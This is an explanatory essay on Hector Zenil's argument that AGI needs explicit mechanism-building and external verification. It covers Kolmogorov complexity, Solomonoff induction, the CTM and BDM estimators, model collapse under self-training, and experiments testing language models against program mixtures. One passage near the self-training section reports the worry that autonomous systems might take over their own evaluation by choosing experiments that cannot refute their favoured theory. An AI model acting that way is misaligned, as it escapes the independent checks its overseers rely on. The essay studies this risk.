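# Hector Zenil on what artificial general intelligence would require

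## Hector Zenil and the theory he starts from

Hector Zenil thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, would have to build explicit models, such as programs or equations, of how its data came about, and test them against evidence it does not control. He argues that training a model to predict the next piece of text more and more accurately does not by itself supply that ability. Zenil is an associate professor in the School of Biomedical Engineering and Imaging Sciences at King's College London. He has two doctorates, one in computer science and one in logic and epistemology, and worked at Oxford, Cambridge and the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm before coming to London, according to King's College London's *Dr Hector Zenil*. He is also the founder and chief executive of Oxford Immune Algorithmics, which trades as Algocyte. His recent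 papers list both King's and the company as affiliations.

Zenil's argument comes from algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science that Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. The theory measures the information in an object by the length of the computer programs that can produce it.

### Two ways to shorten the digits of pi

Statistical compression shortens data by exploiting repetition and uneven symbol frequencies. The crudest kind, run-length encoding, turns 1112334 into 31122314: three 1s, one 2, two 3s, one 4. (That is a digit longer than the original, so the trick only pays when the runs are long.) ZIP and its relatives are cleverer, because they keep a dictionary of phrases that have already occurred, but they live off the same kind of regularity. Their limit is Shannon entropy, the average number of bits per symbol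 that a source requires given how probable each symbol is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A statistical compressor can find almost no patterns to use in the first 2,400 decimal digits of pi. Mathematicians have long believed that pi is "normal", which means that in the long run every digit appears equally often, as does every pair of digits, every triple and so on. A text file uses eight bits for each digit. The compressor can reduce this to about 3.32 bits per digit, or nearly 8,000 bits in all, but no further.

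Yet a short program prints those digits, and will print millions more if left running. One formula for pi takes about 80 characters to write down, or less than 1,000 bits, as Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, point out. Kolmogorov complexity captures this second kind of shortness. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

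$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits, and U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice of U changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, because a program for one machine will run on another if a fixed-length translator is added to it. The translator's length is negligible for a long file, but for a string of a dozen bits it can exceed the length of the rest of the program, which causes problems later.

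Any file that ZIP shortens has a short description, but so do some files that ZIP fails to shorten. The digits of pi are the standard example. Zenil treats finding such a description as a form of understanding, hence the title of his essay *Compression is Comprehension, and the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Digital Computation* (2019).

### Weighting programs

Someone typing digits at random has one chance in 10^2400 of producing the first 2,400 digits of pi. Zenil (2020), in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, compares this with feeding a computer random programs. If a fair coin decides each bit, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2 to the minus n, so the short programs for pi have a far better chance than the digits themselves. Adding up the chances of all the programs that output x gives its algorithmic probability:

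$$m(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|}$$

(To keep the total over all outputs from exceeding 1, the theory admits only programs that are not the opening of a longer valid program.)

The shortest program alone contributes 2 to the minus K(x), so m(x) cannot be smaller than that. Leonid Levin's coding theorem establishes that it cannot be much larger either:

$$K(x) = -\log_2 m(x) + O(1)$$

The O(1) stands for an error that stays below some fixed number of bits however long x gets. An object that random programs often print must therefore have a short program, and one can estimate that program's length without finding it by counting how often the object is printed.

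Solomonoff induction uses the same weights for prediction. It keeps every program whose output agrees with the data so far, weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length, and adds up the weights of the programs that predict each possible next symbol.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, define a class of 177,591 programs, few enough that this sum can be computed exactly. Each program emits an endless sequence of the symbols 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat a single symbol or a block of two to five symbols. The rest look up each new symbol in a table, based on the previous one or two symbols.

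A program uses log2(3), or 1.58, bits for every symbol it has to specify, since each is one of three. A codeword for the kind of program adds 2 bits, or 3 for the table-based rules. A program that repeats a block also takes log2(L) bits to give the block's length L.

| Program | Where the bits come from | Length | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 for ever | 1 symbol (1.58) + kind (2) | 3.58 | 0.102 |
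| Repeat 01 | 2 symbols (3.17) + kind (2) + block length (1) | 6.17 | 0.0169 |
| Table rule using the previous symbol | 4 symbols (6.34) + kind (3) | 9.34 | 0.00188 |
| Table rule using the previous two | 11 symbols (17.43) + kind (3) | 20.43 | 0.00000086 |

Dividing each raw weight by the total for the whole class, 0.8208, gives the shares in the last column. "Output 1 for ever" is log2(3) + 1 = log2(6) bits shorter than "repeat 01", so it gets six times the weight.

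Some longer programs in the class, such as "repeat 11", print the same sequences, and algorithmic probability counts them all. Including them raises the share of the all-1s sequence from 10.2 to 14.6 percent and that of the alternating sequence from 1.7 to 2.5 percent.

Suppose the data begin 0101. "Output 1 for ever" no longer fits. "Repeat 01" still does, and so does "repeat 01012", which predicts that a 2 comes next but takes 12.25 bits and so has about 1.5 percent of the weight of "repeat 01". Over all the programs that still fit, the prediction is about 98 percent for 0 and 1 percent each for 1 and 2. The predictor is quite confident after only four symbols because all but two of the 2,195 programs that still fit predict 0. Its preference for short programs is not the reason, since counting the programs equally would put 0 even higher, at 99.9 percent. The weights do change how much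 each program contributes to the prediction. "Repeat 01" alone holds about 65 percent of the surviving weight, where an equal count would give it one part in 2,195. The weights also depend on how Zenil and his co-authors chose to write programs down. That choice produces the factor of six, and a different sensible code would give a different factor.

### What no algorithm can compute

The sum works for that class because researchers can list every program in it and know how each behaves, but it fails over all possible programs. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) explains why. The obvious way to find K(x), running every program up to about the length of x and keeping the shortest one that prints x, fails because some programs never stop and no general procedure can identify them. This is Alan Turing's halting problem.

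No cleverer method can avoid this problem. Suppose a program could compute K for every string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least a billion bits. Writing "a billion" takes about 30 bits, so the whole program might be a few thousand bits long. That is a contradiction, because no program shorter than a billion bits can print a string that complex.

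One can still approximate K(x) from above by running all the candidate programs for longer and longer and noting the shortest that has printed x so far. This estimate never rises and eventually reaches K(x), but no algorithm can determine in general when it has done so or how far it still has to go. Algorithmic probability is approximated from below, with a total that rises as more programs halt, and the missing part is likewise unknown. The problem carries over to Solomonoff induction, so anyone who wants actual numbers has to limit the programs, the running time or both.

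### Counting the outputs of tiny machines

Zenil and his collaborators limit both. Their Coding Theorem Method (CTM) applies Levin's theorem to Turing machines so small that a computer can run billions of them:

1. Choose a family of machines, say all those with four internal states and two tape symbols.
2. Start each one on a blank tape.
3. Discard the machines that will never halt. Among four-state machines the longest run that ends takes 107 steps, so any machine still going after that will go on for ever.
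4. Count the machines that printed the string s, and divide by the number that halted. Call the result D(s).
5. Set CTM(s) = −log2 D(s).

A string that one in every 1,024 halting machines prints gets a CTM value of 10 bits.

After removing redundant machines, Zenil and colleagues ran about 3.7 billion four-state machines in four hours. The five-state family had 9.7 trillion machines and took 450 days. They cut off each run at 500 steps because nobody then knew the longest possible run. For families with more symbols, the researchers take samples. One sample in *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) yielded about 220 billion halting machines and 39 million different strings. According to *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012), an exponential increase in computing power produces only a linear increase in the length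 of the strings within reach.

CTM picks up some regularities that symbol counts miss. The strings 101010010101 and 011010011001 each have six 0s and six 1s, so by symbol counts they are as random as a 12-bit string can be. The second is the opening of the Thue–Morse sequence, which starts with 0 and grows by repeatedly appending a copy of itself with the 0s and 1s swapped. In the 2016 paper, their CTM values are 29 and 33.1 bits respectively, against a maximum of 37.4 for the strings compared. All of these values exceed the 12 bits needed to write the string out, so they make more sense as a ranking than as measures of how far a string can be compressed.

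CTM covers every string of up to 12 bits and a few of 20 to 30. For anything longer, the Block Decomposition Method (BDM) cuts the object into blocks short enough for the CTM table, looks up each distinct block once, and adds the bits needed to record how many copies there are:

$$\mathrm{BDM}(x) = \sum_{\text{distinct blocks } b} \left[\mathrm{CTM}(b) + \log_2(\text{number of copies of } b)\right]$$

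The string 01100110011001100001 splits into five four-bit blocks, with 0110 occurring four times and 0001 once. If CTM(0110) is 9 bits and CTM(0001) is 8 (both values are invented for illustration), then BDM is 9 + log2(4) + 8 + log2(1) = 19 bits. Adding the CTM values of all five blocks would give 44. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, bases a test of AI models on CTM and BDM.

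### How far to trust the estimates

Vitányi objects to applying the coding theorem to short strings at all. The theorem holds only up to a constant, which he puts at much more than 100 bits in the standard proof, while the complexities being estimated are perhaps 20 bits. An error that large could overwhelm the estimate, and he calls the method "only suggestive". Zenil wrote his 2020 review partly as a rebuttal. He replies that the popular alternative, using a ZIP-style compressor to approximate Kolmogorov complexity, measures entropy and would miss the program that generates pi.

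Vitányi largely concedes the point about pi. In his own work with compressors, he assumes that natural data contain no such mathematical constructs, in which case a good compressor gets close to the true complexity. So part of the disagreement is about how often short hidden programs generate the data that people care about. If they generate much of it, compressors miss something important, but if they rarely do, CTM's enormous calculations add little.

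The defence concerning the constant itself is empirical. The 2016 paper cites agreement between CTM rankings from different families of Turing machines and from cellular automata (rows or grids of cells that update by a fixed local rule), and a near-perfect match between CTM values and the number of instructions the machines used to print each string. This is decent evidence that the ranking is stable among small, simple machines, but it does not provide the bound Vitányi wanted on the distance to K on a universal machine.

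BDM also introduces errors. Its value changes with the block size and with the treatment of leftover symbols at the edges. If the blocks do not overlap, their order does not affect the score, so every reshuffling of the five blocks above also scores 19 bits. Overlapping blocks fix this but overestimate the total. Zenil and colleagues compared BDM with CTM on all 4,096 strings of 12 bits. The best setting reached a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.42 for entropy, but it used blocks of 11 bits, almost the whole string.

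BDM also counts the full complexity of each of two different blocks when one short program would generate both, such as a block and its copy with 0s and 1s swapped. Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, including Zenil, propose a version that counts only the difference between them in *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (2026). They prove that finding the best such description is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

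BDM has a more serious problem with long objects. Only 4,096 different 12-bit blocks exist, so once an object is long enough to contain most of them, the CTM part of the sum stops growing and only the copy counts change. Zenil and colleagues prove that BDM then behaves like Shannon entropy. Short stretches of pi score as less random under CTM than under entropy. But if pi is normal, a very long stretch contains every block about equally often, as a long run of coin tosses would, so BDM gives the two nearly the same value. On long data, BDM does not detect the kind of regularity that the pi example was meant to show.

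Exhaustive search will not reach programs long enough to describe most real data, so something has to suggest which programs are worth trying. Neurosymbolic AI combines trained neural networks with explicit symbols such as programs, rules or proofs. In their 2026 paper, Zenil and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a neural network can propose a candidate program, a symbolic component can make its structure explicit, and an outside observation or checker determines whether the program is accepted.

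## What Zenil says general intelligence requires

According to Zenil, a neural network that proposes candidate programs would do only the first part of what general intelligence requires. A generally intelligent system would also have to work out what each program implies beyond the data and check those implications, roughly as a scientist does.

### Compression as comprehension

According to Zenil, an agent understands a phenomenon when it has a short model that regenerates the data and predicts what comes next. His essay *Compression is Comprehension, and the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Digital Computation* appeared in a book about Chaitin's life and work. Chaitin had already written of "the thesis that understanding is compression" in *On the intelligibility of the universe* (2002).

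Planetary motion is an example. Newton's law of gravitation replaces centuries of tables with one equation plus a mass, a position and a velocity for each body, and it also gives positions for nights when nobody looked. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the law was slightly wrong about Mercury. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun shifts around its orbit faster than the law predicts. Astronomers now put the difference at 43 arcseconds a century, a little over a hundredth of a degree. A special correction for Mercury would take few bits, but it would have no consequences for anything else. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, yields the 43 arcseconds without any adjustment for Mercury. It also implies that the Sun bends starlight by twice the Newtonian amount, which astronomers first checked in 1919.

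One objection to linking compression with understanding is that ZIP programs compress files but aren't thought to understand them. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) replies that all compression involves some sensitivity to structure, but that "compression alone underdetermines what is understood". When ZIP compresses a table of planetary positions, for example, it exploits repeated strings of digits, which are a feature of the table, not of the planets.

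Zenil similarly calls compression necessary for comprehension but does not equate it with intelligence. King's College London's publicity is less careful, describing his SuperARC test as one that "defines intelligence in terms of recursive compression". Compression is closely tied to prediction. A predictor that gives the next symbol a probability p can encode that symbol in −log2 p bits, so every improvement in prediction shortens the code. Next-token training is therefore a kind of compression, and Zenil needs a reason beyond compression for thinking that it falls short.

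### Several mechanisms for the same data

Another of his reasons is that data rarely determine which mechanism produced them. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit the rule "list the even numbers", which gives 10 next. They also fit the formula 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4), which gives 34. A preference for short programs favours 10, but Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in their paper on language models and Solomonoff induction, state that simplicity is only a prior and that a short program may fit the data for the wrong reason.

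Le Verrier had such a program. He explained Mercury's drift by the pull of an unseen planet inside its orbit, later called Vulcan. The guess was sensible because the same reasoning about Uranus had led astronomers to Neptune in 1846. A hidden planet and a new theory of gravity could both account for Mercury's orbit, so fitting the orbit more accurately would not have decided between them. Astronomers had to look for Vulcan, and they never found it.

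Zenil and colleagues call this an identification failure, meaning that several mechanisms within reach remain compatible with the evidence. They distinguish it from three other ways a search can fail. The language may have no concise way to express an adequate mechanism, as when an astronomer can only describe Newtonian forces and hidden bodies. An adequate mechanism may be too long or too slow for the available computing budget. Or the search may miss an adequate mechanism that is within budget, or test it badly.

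The budget matters to Zenil because it gives extra computation a different job from the one it has in next-token training. For a budget c and observed data x, the programs a search can consider are

$$\mathcal{G}_c(x) = \{p : |p| \le L(c),\ U(p)\text{ begins with }x\text{ within }T(c)\text{ steps}\}$$

where L(c) is the longest program allowed and T(c) the longest running time. Raising either limit can bring in an explanation that was out of reach before, although the data have not changed. More computation spent on a fixed network and a fixed next-token objective only improves the fit. That contrast is fair as far as it goes, but scaling also means larger networks, which can represent more functions. And raising the limits soon becomes unaffordable, as it did with CTM.

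### Algorithmic Information Dynamics

Zenil's tool for inferring mechanisms from data is Algorithmic Information Dynamics (AID). It changes one part of an object at a time, re-estimates the object's complexity (usually with BDM), and records the difference.

The earlier string 01100110011001100001 has four copies of 0110 and one 0001, which gave it a BDM score of 9 + log2(4) + 8 = 19 bits. Deleting a copy of 0110 lowers the score by only 0.4 bits, to 9 + log2(3) + 8 = 18.6. Deleting 0001 lowers it by 8 bits, to 9 + log2(4) = 11. Sorting the blocks by the size of the drop groups the four copies of 0110 together and sets 0001 apart, which suggests that a separate process added it.

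Zenil, Kiani and colleagues turn this into a general method in *Algorithmic Causal Deconvolution of Intertwined Data and Networks by Generating Mechanism* (2018; journal version 2019). They aim to split an observation into "its most likely algorithmic generative sources" without labelled examples. Suppose someone connects a highly regular network to a random one and shows you only the result. Removing a link from the regular part spoils a pattern, so the description of the whole network tends to get no shorter and may get longer, whereas removing a link from the random part leaves less to describe. Sorting the links by their effect on the description should therefore separate the two networks.

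The sorting does not always work. If four copies of 1001 follow four copies of 0110, and both blocks have the same CTM value, deleting any single block lowers the score by the same 0.4 bits, so the drops don't distinguish the two halves. Cutting or perturbing the string differently might distinguish them, but the result would then depend on the analyst's choices, as Zenil and colleagues acknowledge.

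I am also wary of the word "causal" here if it suggests an experiment. Deleting a link from a data file only re-examines old observations and doesn't produce new ones, as cutting a wire would. AID can help researchers choose which parts of a system to intervene on, but Zenil and his co-authors now say explicitly that complexity alone does not identify causal truth.

### A model that imitates itself

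The last step is to test the proposed mechanism. Zenil and his co-authors use "symbolic model synthesis" to mean constructing, manipulating and testing explicit mechanisms such as programs, equations or causal models. They define it by what a system does, so a neural network that reliably builds such mechanisms, derives consequences from them and tests those consequences would qualify without a separate symbolic module. They would not count a symbolic module that only rewrites the network's own assertions in a neater form.

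The test has to be independent of the system being tested. It can be a proof checker, a laboratory measurement, or a timer that measures how fast a piece of code runs. The rules of a game also work. A program can improve by playing against itself because, although it generates all the moves, the rules determine who wins.

Without any such test, a model learning from its own output has nothing to pull it in a better direction. Let Q be the model's current distribution over outputs and R its successor's. If the successor trains on samples from Q with the usual next-token loss, its expected loss is

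$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[-\log_2 R(x)] = H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

The entropy H(Q) does not depend on the successor. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much R differs from Q. It is never negative and equals zero only when R = Q, so the best successor is an exact copy.

The loss even penalises a successor that happens to be right. Suppose the current model predicts a 70 percent chance of rain on a certain kind of day, when the true figure is 90 percent. When the loss is calculated against the current model's output, a copy that also predicts 70 percent has an expected loss of 0.88 bits, while a successor that predicts 90 percent has an expected loss of 1.10 bits. Training would push the successor back towards 70 percent.

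In practice, each generation trains on a finite sample, which makes matters worse. Zenil and colleagues analyze a model that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes and estimates their frequencies from N samples of its predecessor's output. The chance that two random outputs differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each generation. With 1,000 samples per generation, this average falls to about 37 percent of its original value after 1,000 generations. Eventually the model assigns all the probability to one outcome, which is determined by chance.

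This bears on the intelligence explosion, the mathematician I. J. Good's idea from the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off a run of ever faster improvement. Zenil and his co-authors argue that this would take more than a model that writes its successor's training data, because generating candidates is the easy part. Something also has to recognise which candidates are better, and it has to stay reliable while the system it evaluates, and perhaps the evaluator itself, keeps changing. Zenil and his co-authors give no date or probability for an intelligence explosion or for AGI, and they do not claim that symbolic model synthesis would be enough for general intelligence.

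The derivation does not apply to a developer who trains a model on programs that passed their tests or proofs that a checker accepted, because the tests and the checker supply the missing direction. Zenil and his co-authors agree, and they allow that a highly autonomous system could keep improving if it ran its own experiments. They worry about systems that gradually take over their own evaluation, for instance by choosing experiments that could never refute their leading theory. Human review may be a weak safeguard. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence*, which Zenil wrote with a large group of scientists, raises the possibility of "alien hypotheses" that fit the evidence but that people struggle to recognise or validate.

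### Forty-eight hidden rules

Zenil and colleagues offer two small experiments in support. Both use 11,250 deterministic rules, drawn from four families, that produce sequences of 0s and 1s. Some rules repeat a block, for example, and others combine earlier bits to get the next one. The researchers picked 48 target rules, 12 from each family, for which the opening bits were ambiguous.

In one experiment, every predictor saw the first 16 bits of a sequence and had to predict the next 64. Some predictors searched the collection for rules that fitted the 16 bits, with a limit on program length that rose from 4 bits to 26. They differed in how they weighted the rules they found. The others learned only from the 16 bits. They were two standard statistical predictors and a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Guessing at random would score about 0.5.

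| Predictor | Accuracy on the next 64 bits | Rules recovered exactly, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| All fitting rules, weighted equally | 0.748 | 8 |
| Fitting rules, weighted by a code-length estimate (pyCDM) | 0.717 | 18 |
| Fitting rules, weighted by program length | 0.654 | 5 |
| Fitting rules, weighted by BDM | 0.643 | 13 |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov predictor (statistical) | 0.571 | 6 |
| Small transformer | 0.544 | 0 |
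| Context-tree weighting (statistical) | 0.538 | 1 |

The predictors that searched for rules were clearly more accurate, but they had the large advantage of starting with a list of 11,250 rules that included the correct one. The transformer had two layers and was trained for 450 steps on only 16 bits. Its loss on the next bit was 6.89, while giving both values equal probability every time would have produced a loss of no more than 1, so it often gave a high probability to the wrong bit. Zenil and his co-authors say this transformer does not stand in for a frontier language model. A fairer comparison would first train the network on many other sequences from the same four families.

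The results also do not favour short programs. Weighting the surviving rules equally scored 0.748, against 0.654 for weighting them by program length. This is weaker evidence against Solomonoff's theory than it may seem, because the researchers chose equal numbers of targets from each family instead of drawing them in proportion to their weights. A preference for short programs helps when short programs occur more often. Still, the gain here came from having the list of rules, and the researchers concede that their evidence supports searching among mechanisms better than it supports any particular measure of simplicity. Weighting by program length exactly recovered five rules, one fewer than the Krichevsky–Trofimov predictor, which did not search for rules.

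Context-tree weighting had a far lower next-bit loss than the transformer, 0.81 against 6.89, but was no better at predicting the 64 bits that followed. So a predictor can compress much better without getting any closer to the rule, at least on sequences this short. This fits Zenil's view that compression alone is not comprehension.

The other experiment tested the loop. The program started each run with 8 true bits, searched for rules that fitted them, then added more bits over 14 rounds. In closed self-training, the leading rule at that point generated each new bit. In a second version, the true rule supplied a bit at a random position. In a third, the program chose the position where its leading rules' predictions differed most, and the true rule supplied that bit.

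Closed self-training finished with an accuracy of 0.538, about where it began, and recovered one of the 48 rules. Random checking reached 0.990 and recovered 42, while choosing which bit to check reached 1.000 and recovered all 48. Throughout, all three versions agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so a system's check of its own consistency alone would not have revealed any errors.

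Closed self-training seems to have had little chance of winning, because identifying one rule among 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits of information and this version received only its original 8. The other two received up to 14 more true bits. None of the loops used a neural network, so the experiment illustrates the logic of the argument but is not evidence about language models. Comparing the two checked versions is more informative, since both could receive the same number of true bits. Checking random bits took an average of 7.25 rounds to find the rule, while choosing which bit to check took 5.04, counting each failure as 15 rounds. The program gained by checking bits on which its theories disagreed, much as astronomers did when they looked for Vulcan.

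### How the claim has changed

Zenil has weakened his claim over time, which I think improves it. The SuperARC paper held that progress towards general intelligence requires combining language models with symbolic approaches. In the current version of the 2026 paper, a neural network can meet the requirement by itself if it builds and tests mechanisms.

That paper first appeared in January 2026, and an earlier version of it went further in several places. Zenil and colleagues wrote there that an intelligence explosion by fully autonomous self-imitation was "mathematically incompatible with sustained growth". They also argued that models would collapse if the share of real data in their training fell towards zero. The current version withdraws this. If a fraction α of the training data is real, one round of ideal training multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. Let the fraction fall as 1/2,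 1/3, 1/4 and so on. After T rounds the remaining error is 1/(T + 1) of the original, so it vanishes even though the share of real data does too. If the fraction falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the original error stays for ever. What matters is the total correction over time. (With finite samples, the samples must also grow fast enough to keep the noise down.)

The other retraction concerns the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about where they came from. The earlier version claimed that a preference for short programs gets around this limit by adding outside information. This is wrong because a fixed list of programs is the same whatever mechanism produced the data, so it carries no information about that mechanism. The current version claims only that a good search can find what the data already contain. For instance, the product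 of two large primes determines its factors, but finding them still takes computation.

Zenil and his co-authors also now accept more kinds of outside checks. Earlier they said that a checker prevents collapse only where a formal, executable environment determines the right answer, which excluded most of science. They now count experiments and measured performance too, but warn that any of these checks can fail.

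The broader definition makes the thesis harder to refute. Zenil and his co-authors say that a system which only imitates distributions would count against their thesis if it kept making externally verified discoveries across changing domains without independent evaluation or anything equivalent to building mechanisms. But a defender could always say that a large network that made such discoveries must have built mechanisms internally. The paper's only criterion for deciding this is loose. The system must be able to expose the structure it has learned well enough to derive and test consequences from it. Whether a system has independent evaluation is easier to check, since researchers can look at what data and scores it receives and where they come from.

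## The case for scaling, and tests of whether language models find programs

Many people who expect larger trained networks to reach AGI agree with Zenil that such a system needs models of how things work. But unlike him, they think a network will build these models on its own, without anyone adding them, once it predicts well enough, because at some point nothing else will improve its predictions.

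### The argument from prediction

Scaling means improving AI mainly by using more computation, data and parameters. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction loss falls smoothly as computation grows, by about 11 percent for every tenfold increase. This loss does not directly measure reasoning. But as it fell, models gained abilities such as translation and arithmetic without separate training for them, and advocates of scaling expect this to continue.

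By September 2026 some of the people building these models thought they had achieved AGI. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said after the release of its GPT-6 Astra model, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Brockman gave no definition or test. It also reports Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose goals and workings an AI has to discover without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Discovering how an unfamiliar environment works is close to what Zenil means by finding a mechanism, so his view has to accommodate this result. But the scores don't show how much of the ability came from scale and how much from other changes in training or software.

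In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil said that the deep-learning school was "more right than I believed at the beginning", but he remained sceptical that language models do higher-level reasoning.

One version of the case for scaling starts from Zenil's own premise that prediction and compression go together. Suppose a text contains "4,817 × 293 = 1,411,381". A predictor that uses only digit frequencies gives each digit of the answer a probability of about one in ten, so it needs about 23 bits to encode all seven, while a predictor that can multiply needs almost none. With enough text of this kind, learning to multiply becomes the most efficient way to lower the loss, and the same should hold for whatever else produces text, from the rules of chess to the motives of a character in a novel.

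Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar argument in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute. He treated Kolmogorov complexity as the limit of what a compressor could achieve, and the training of a large network as a practical search for programs. The same year, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, could compress patches of images to 43 percent of their original size, compared with 58 percent for PNG. The 43 percent figure excludes the model, which anyone decompressing the images would also need. The model's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, compared with one gigabyte for the original images, and would count toward Kolmogorov complexity.

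In *Understanding Is Compression*, Li and colleagues used large models to compress audio about twice as well as the standard FLAC format, and described such models as approximating Solomonoff induction. Zenil and colleagues reply that beating particular compressors shows only that a model finds more statistical regularity than those compressors do. They would find a test more convincing if it used sequences that ZIP compresses equally well but that take programs of very different lengths to generate.

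### Is next-token training Solomonoff induction?

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, turn the comparison into a construction. They use a trained language model to compress a string x, then pack the result and the decoding instructions into a program for a universal machine. The program prints x, so it is one of those that Solomonoff's sum counts. Varying a random seed s gives a whole family of such programs, with a combined weight of

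$$\overline{M}_\theta(x) = \sum_s 2^{-\ell(\bar f_\theta(x,s))} \le M(x)$$

Here ℓ is the length of the program built with seed s, and M(x) is the weight of all programs whose output begins with x. Training that lowers the model's loss on x shortens these programs and raises their weight. Wan and Mei therefore interpret training as a search for shorter programs.

But the left side can rise a long way and still be far from the right. Suppose training cuts the compressed length of x from 100 bits to 60, ignoring the fixed overhead. The weight of the model's program rises about a trillionfold. If an unrelated 20-bit program also prints x, its weight is still about a trillion times larger. In a later version, Wan and Mei state the necessary assumption that the constructed weight is already close to Solomonoff's. Zenil and his co-authors do not dispute the construction, but they argue that the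 resemblance to Solomonoff induction comes from the added coding machinery and that assumption, and does not follow from the training loss.

They give the same reason they gave about self-training, that the loss is lowest when a model exactly reproduces its training distribution. The loss formula does not weight programs by their length.

That is correct, but the data can supply a weighting that the formula lacks. Suppose each training sequence records the flips of a different coin, and the coins' biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Although the loss has no term for the biases, the predictor that minimises it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. This is the average over all possible biases, weighted by how well each fits the flips so far. After three heads in a row, it is 4/5. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* makes the general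 point that a language model does not explicitly carry out Solomonoff induction, but next-token training across many tasks implicitly trains it to make Bayesian predictions from the preceding text.

If random programs generate the data instead of coins, and short programs come up more often, the predictor that minimizes the same loss is a mixture of programs that gives shorter ones more weight. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks in roughly this way, on sequences generated by universal Turing machines. Zenil and his co-authors respond that the result came from the researchers' choice of data. That is a fair point, but people also choose the data for language models, and nobody knows how closely the mix of processes that produces human text matches a weighting by program length. Zenil and his co-authors concede that a network could learn a limited form of Solomonoff induction,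 so experiments are needed to find out whether existing networks have.

### Twenty-six models and a code that only counts

For their experiment, they returned to the 177,591 small programs that emit sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s. They fed streams of these digits to 26 open models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the next digit. They compared the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which uses only how often each digit has appeared and so cannot detect a repeating pattern such as 012012012. If k of the first n digits were 2s, KT assigns a probability of (k + ½)/(n + 3/2) to the next digit being a 2.

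A predictor that averages over many hypotheses has a useful guarantee against even this crude rival. If KT is one of the hypotheses and has a weight of 0.10, the mixture M gives any sequence at least a tenth of the probability that KT gives it:

$$M(x) \ge 0.10 \cdot \mathrm{KT}(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad -\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \mathrm{KT}(x) + \log_2 10$$

Since log2(10) is 3.32, the mixture's total loss cannot exceed KT's by more than 3.32 bits, however long the sequence. Zenil and colleagues built such a mixture, which trailed KT by at most 3.316 bits. A small network they trained on sequences from the same programs trailed KT by 112.4 bits and was still losing about 5 bits per digit.

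All 26 language models missed the 3.32-bit mark. On each model's worst stream, the best model was 4.5 bits behind KT after 24 digits, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. The worst model's deficit averages more than 5 bits a digit, while giving the three digits equal probability would lose only 1.58 bits a digit, so this model must often have been confident and wrong.

The 3.32-bit allowance, however, comes from the researchers' choice of 0.10 as the weight. With a weight of 0.001, the allowance would be about 10 bits, and the best model would pass. In full Solomonoff induction, KT's weight depends on the length of the programs that implement it. If the shortest were 100 bits long, Solomonoff's predictor could fall nearly 100 bits behind without breaking its guarantee. A gap after 24 digits therefore can't show that a model is unlike Solomonoff induction, though a gap that kept growing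 forever would.

Zenil and his co-authors accept this, and they followed some of the models for 256 digits. The three that came closest settled roughly 7 to 13 bits behind KT, much as a mixture that gave KT a small weight would. Three others kept falling further behind, but their extra loss per digit shrank. This is some evidence that ordinary training doesn't reliably provide the guarantee, but also that a few models have something like it, at least over 256 digits.

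Even that reading is uncertain because of how the researchers obtained the probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but they kept only those for 0, 1 and 2 and rescaled them to add up to 1. For one model, this discarded as much as 83 percent of the probability. The three models that settled were also the ones that put the most probability on tokens other than 0, 1 and 2.

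In 80 of 91 runs, the researchers also rejected the hypothesis that a model's predictions were some weighted average of the 177,591 programs. That result means little, because a model trained on much of the internet should assign some probability to sequences that none of these programs produces.

If Zenil were wrong about scaling, one might expect larger models to behave more like the program-weighted mixture. On a scale where that mixture is at 0 and KT is at 1, the Qwen3.5 models moved toward the mixture as they grew, from 1.42 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.08 at 27 billion. The Gemma models moved away from it, from 0.70 at 2 billion to 1.63 at 31 billion. When the researchers put a space after each digit, most of the Qwen trend disappeared, and one Gemma model fell from 2.47 to −1.74. Because the measure is so sensitive to formatting, Zenil and his co-authors reasonably conclude that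 they have established no effect of size in either direction.

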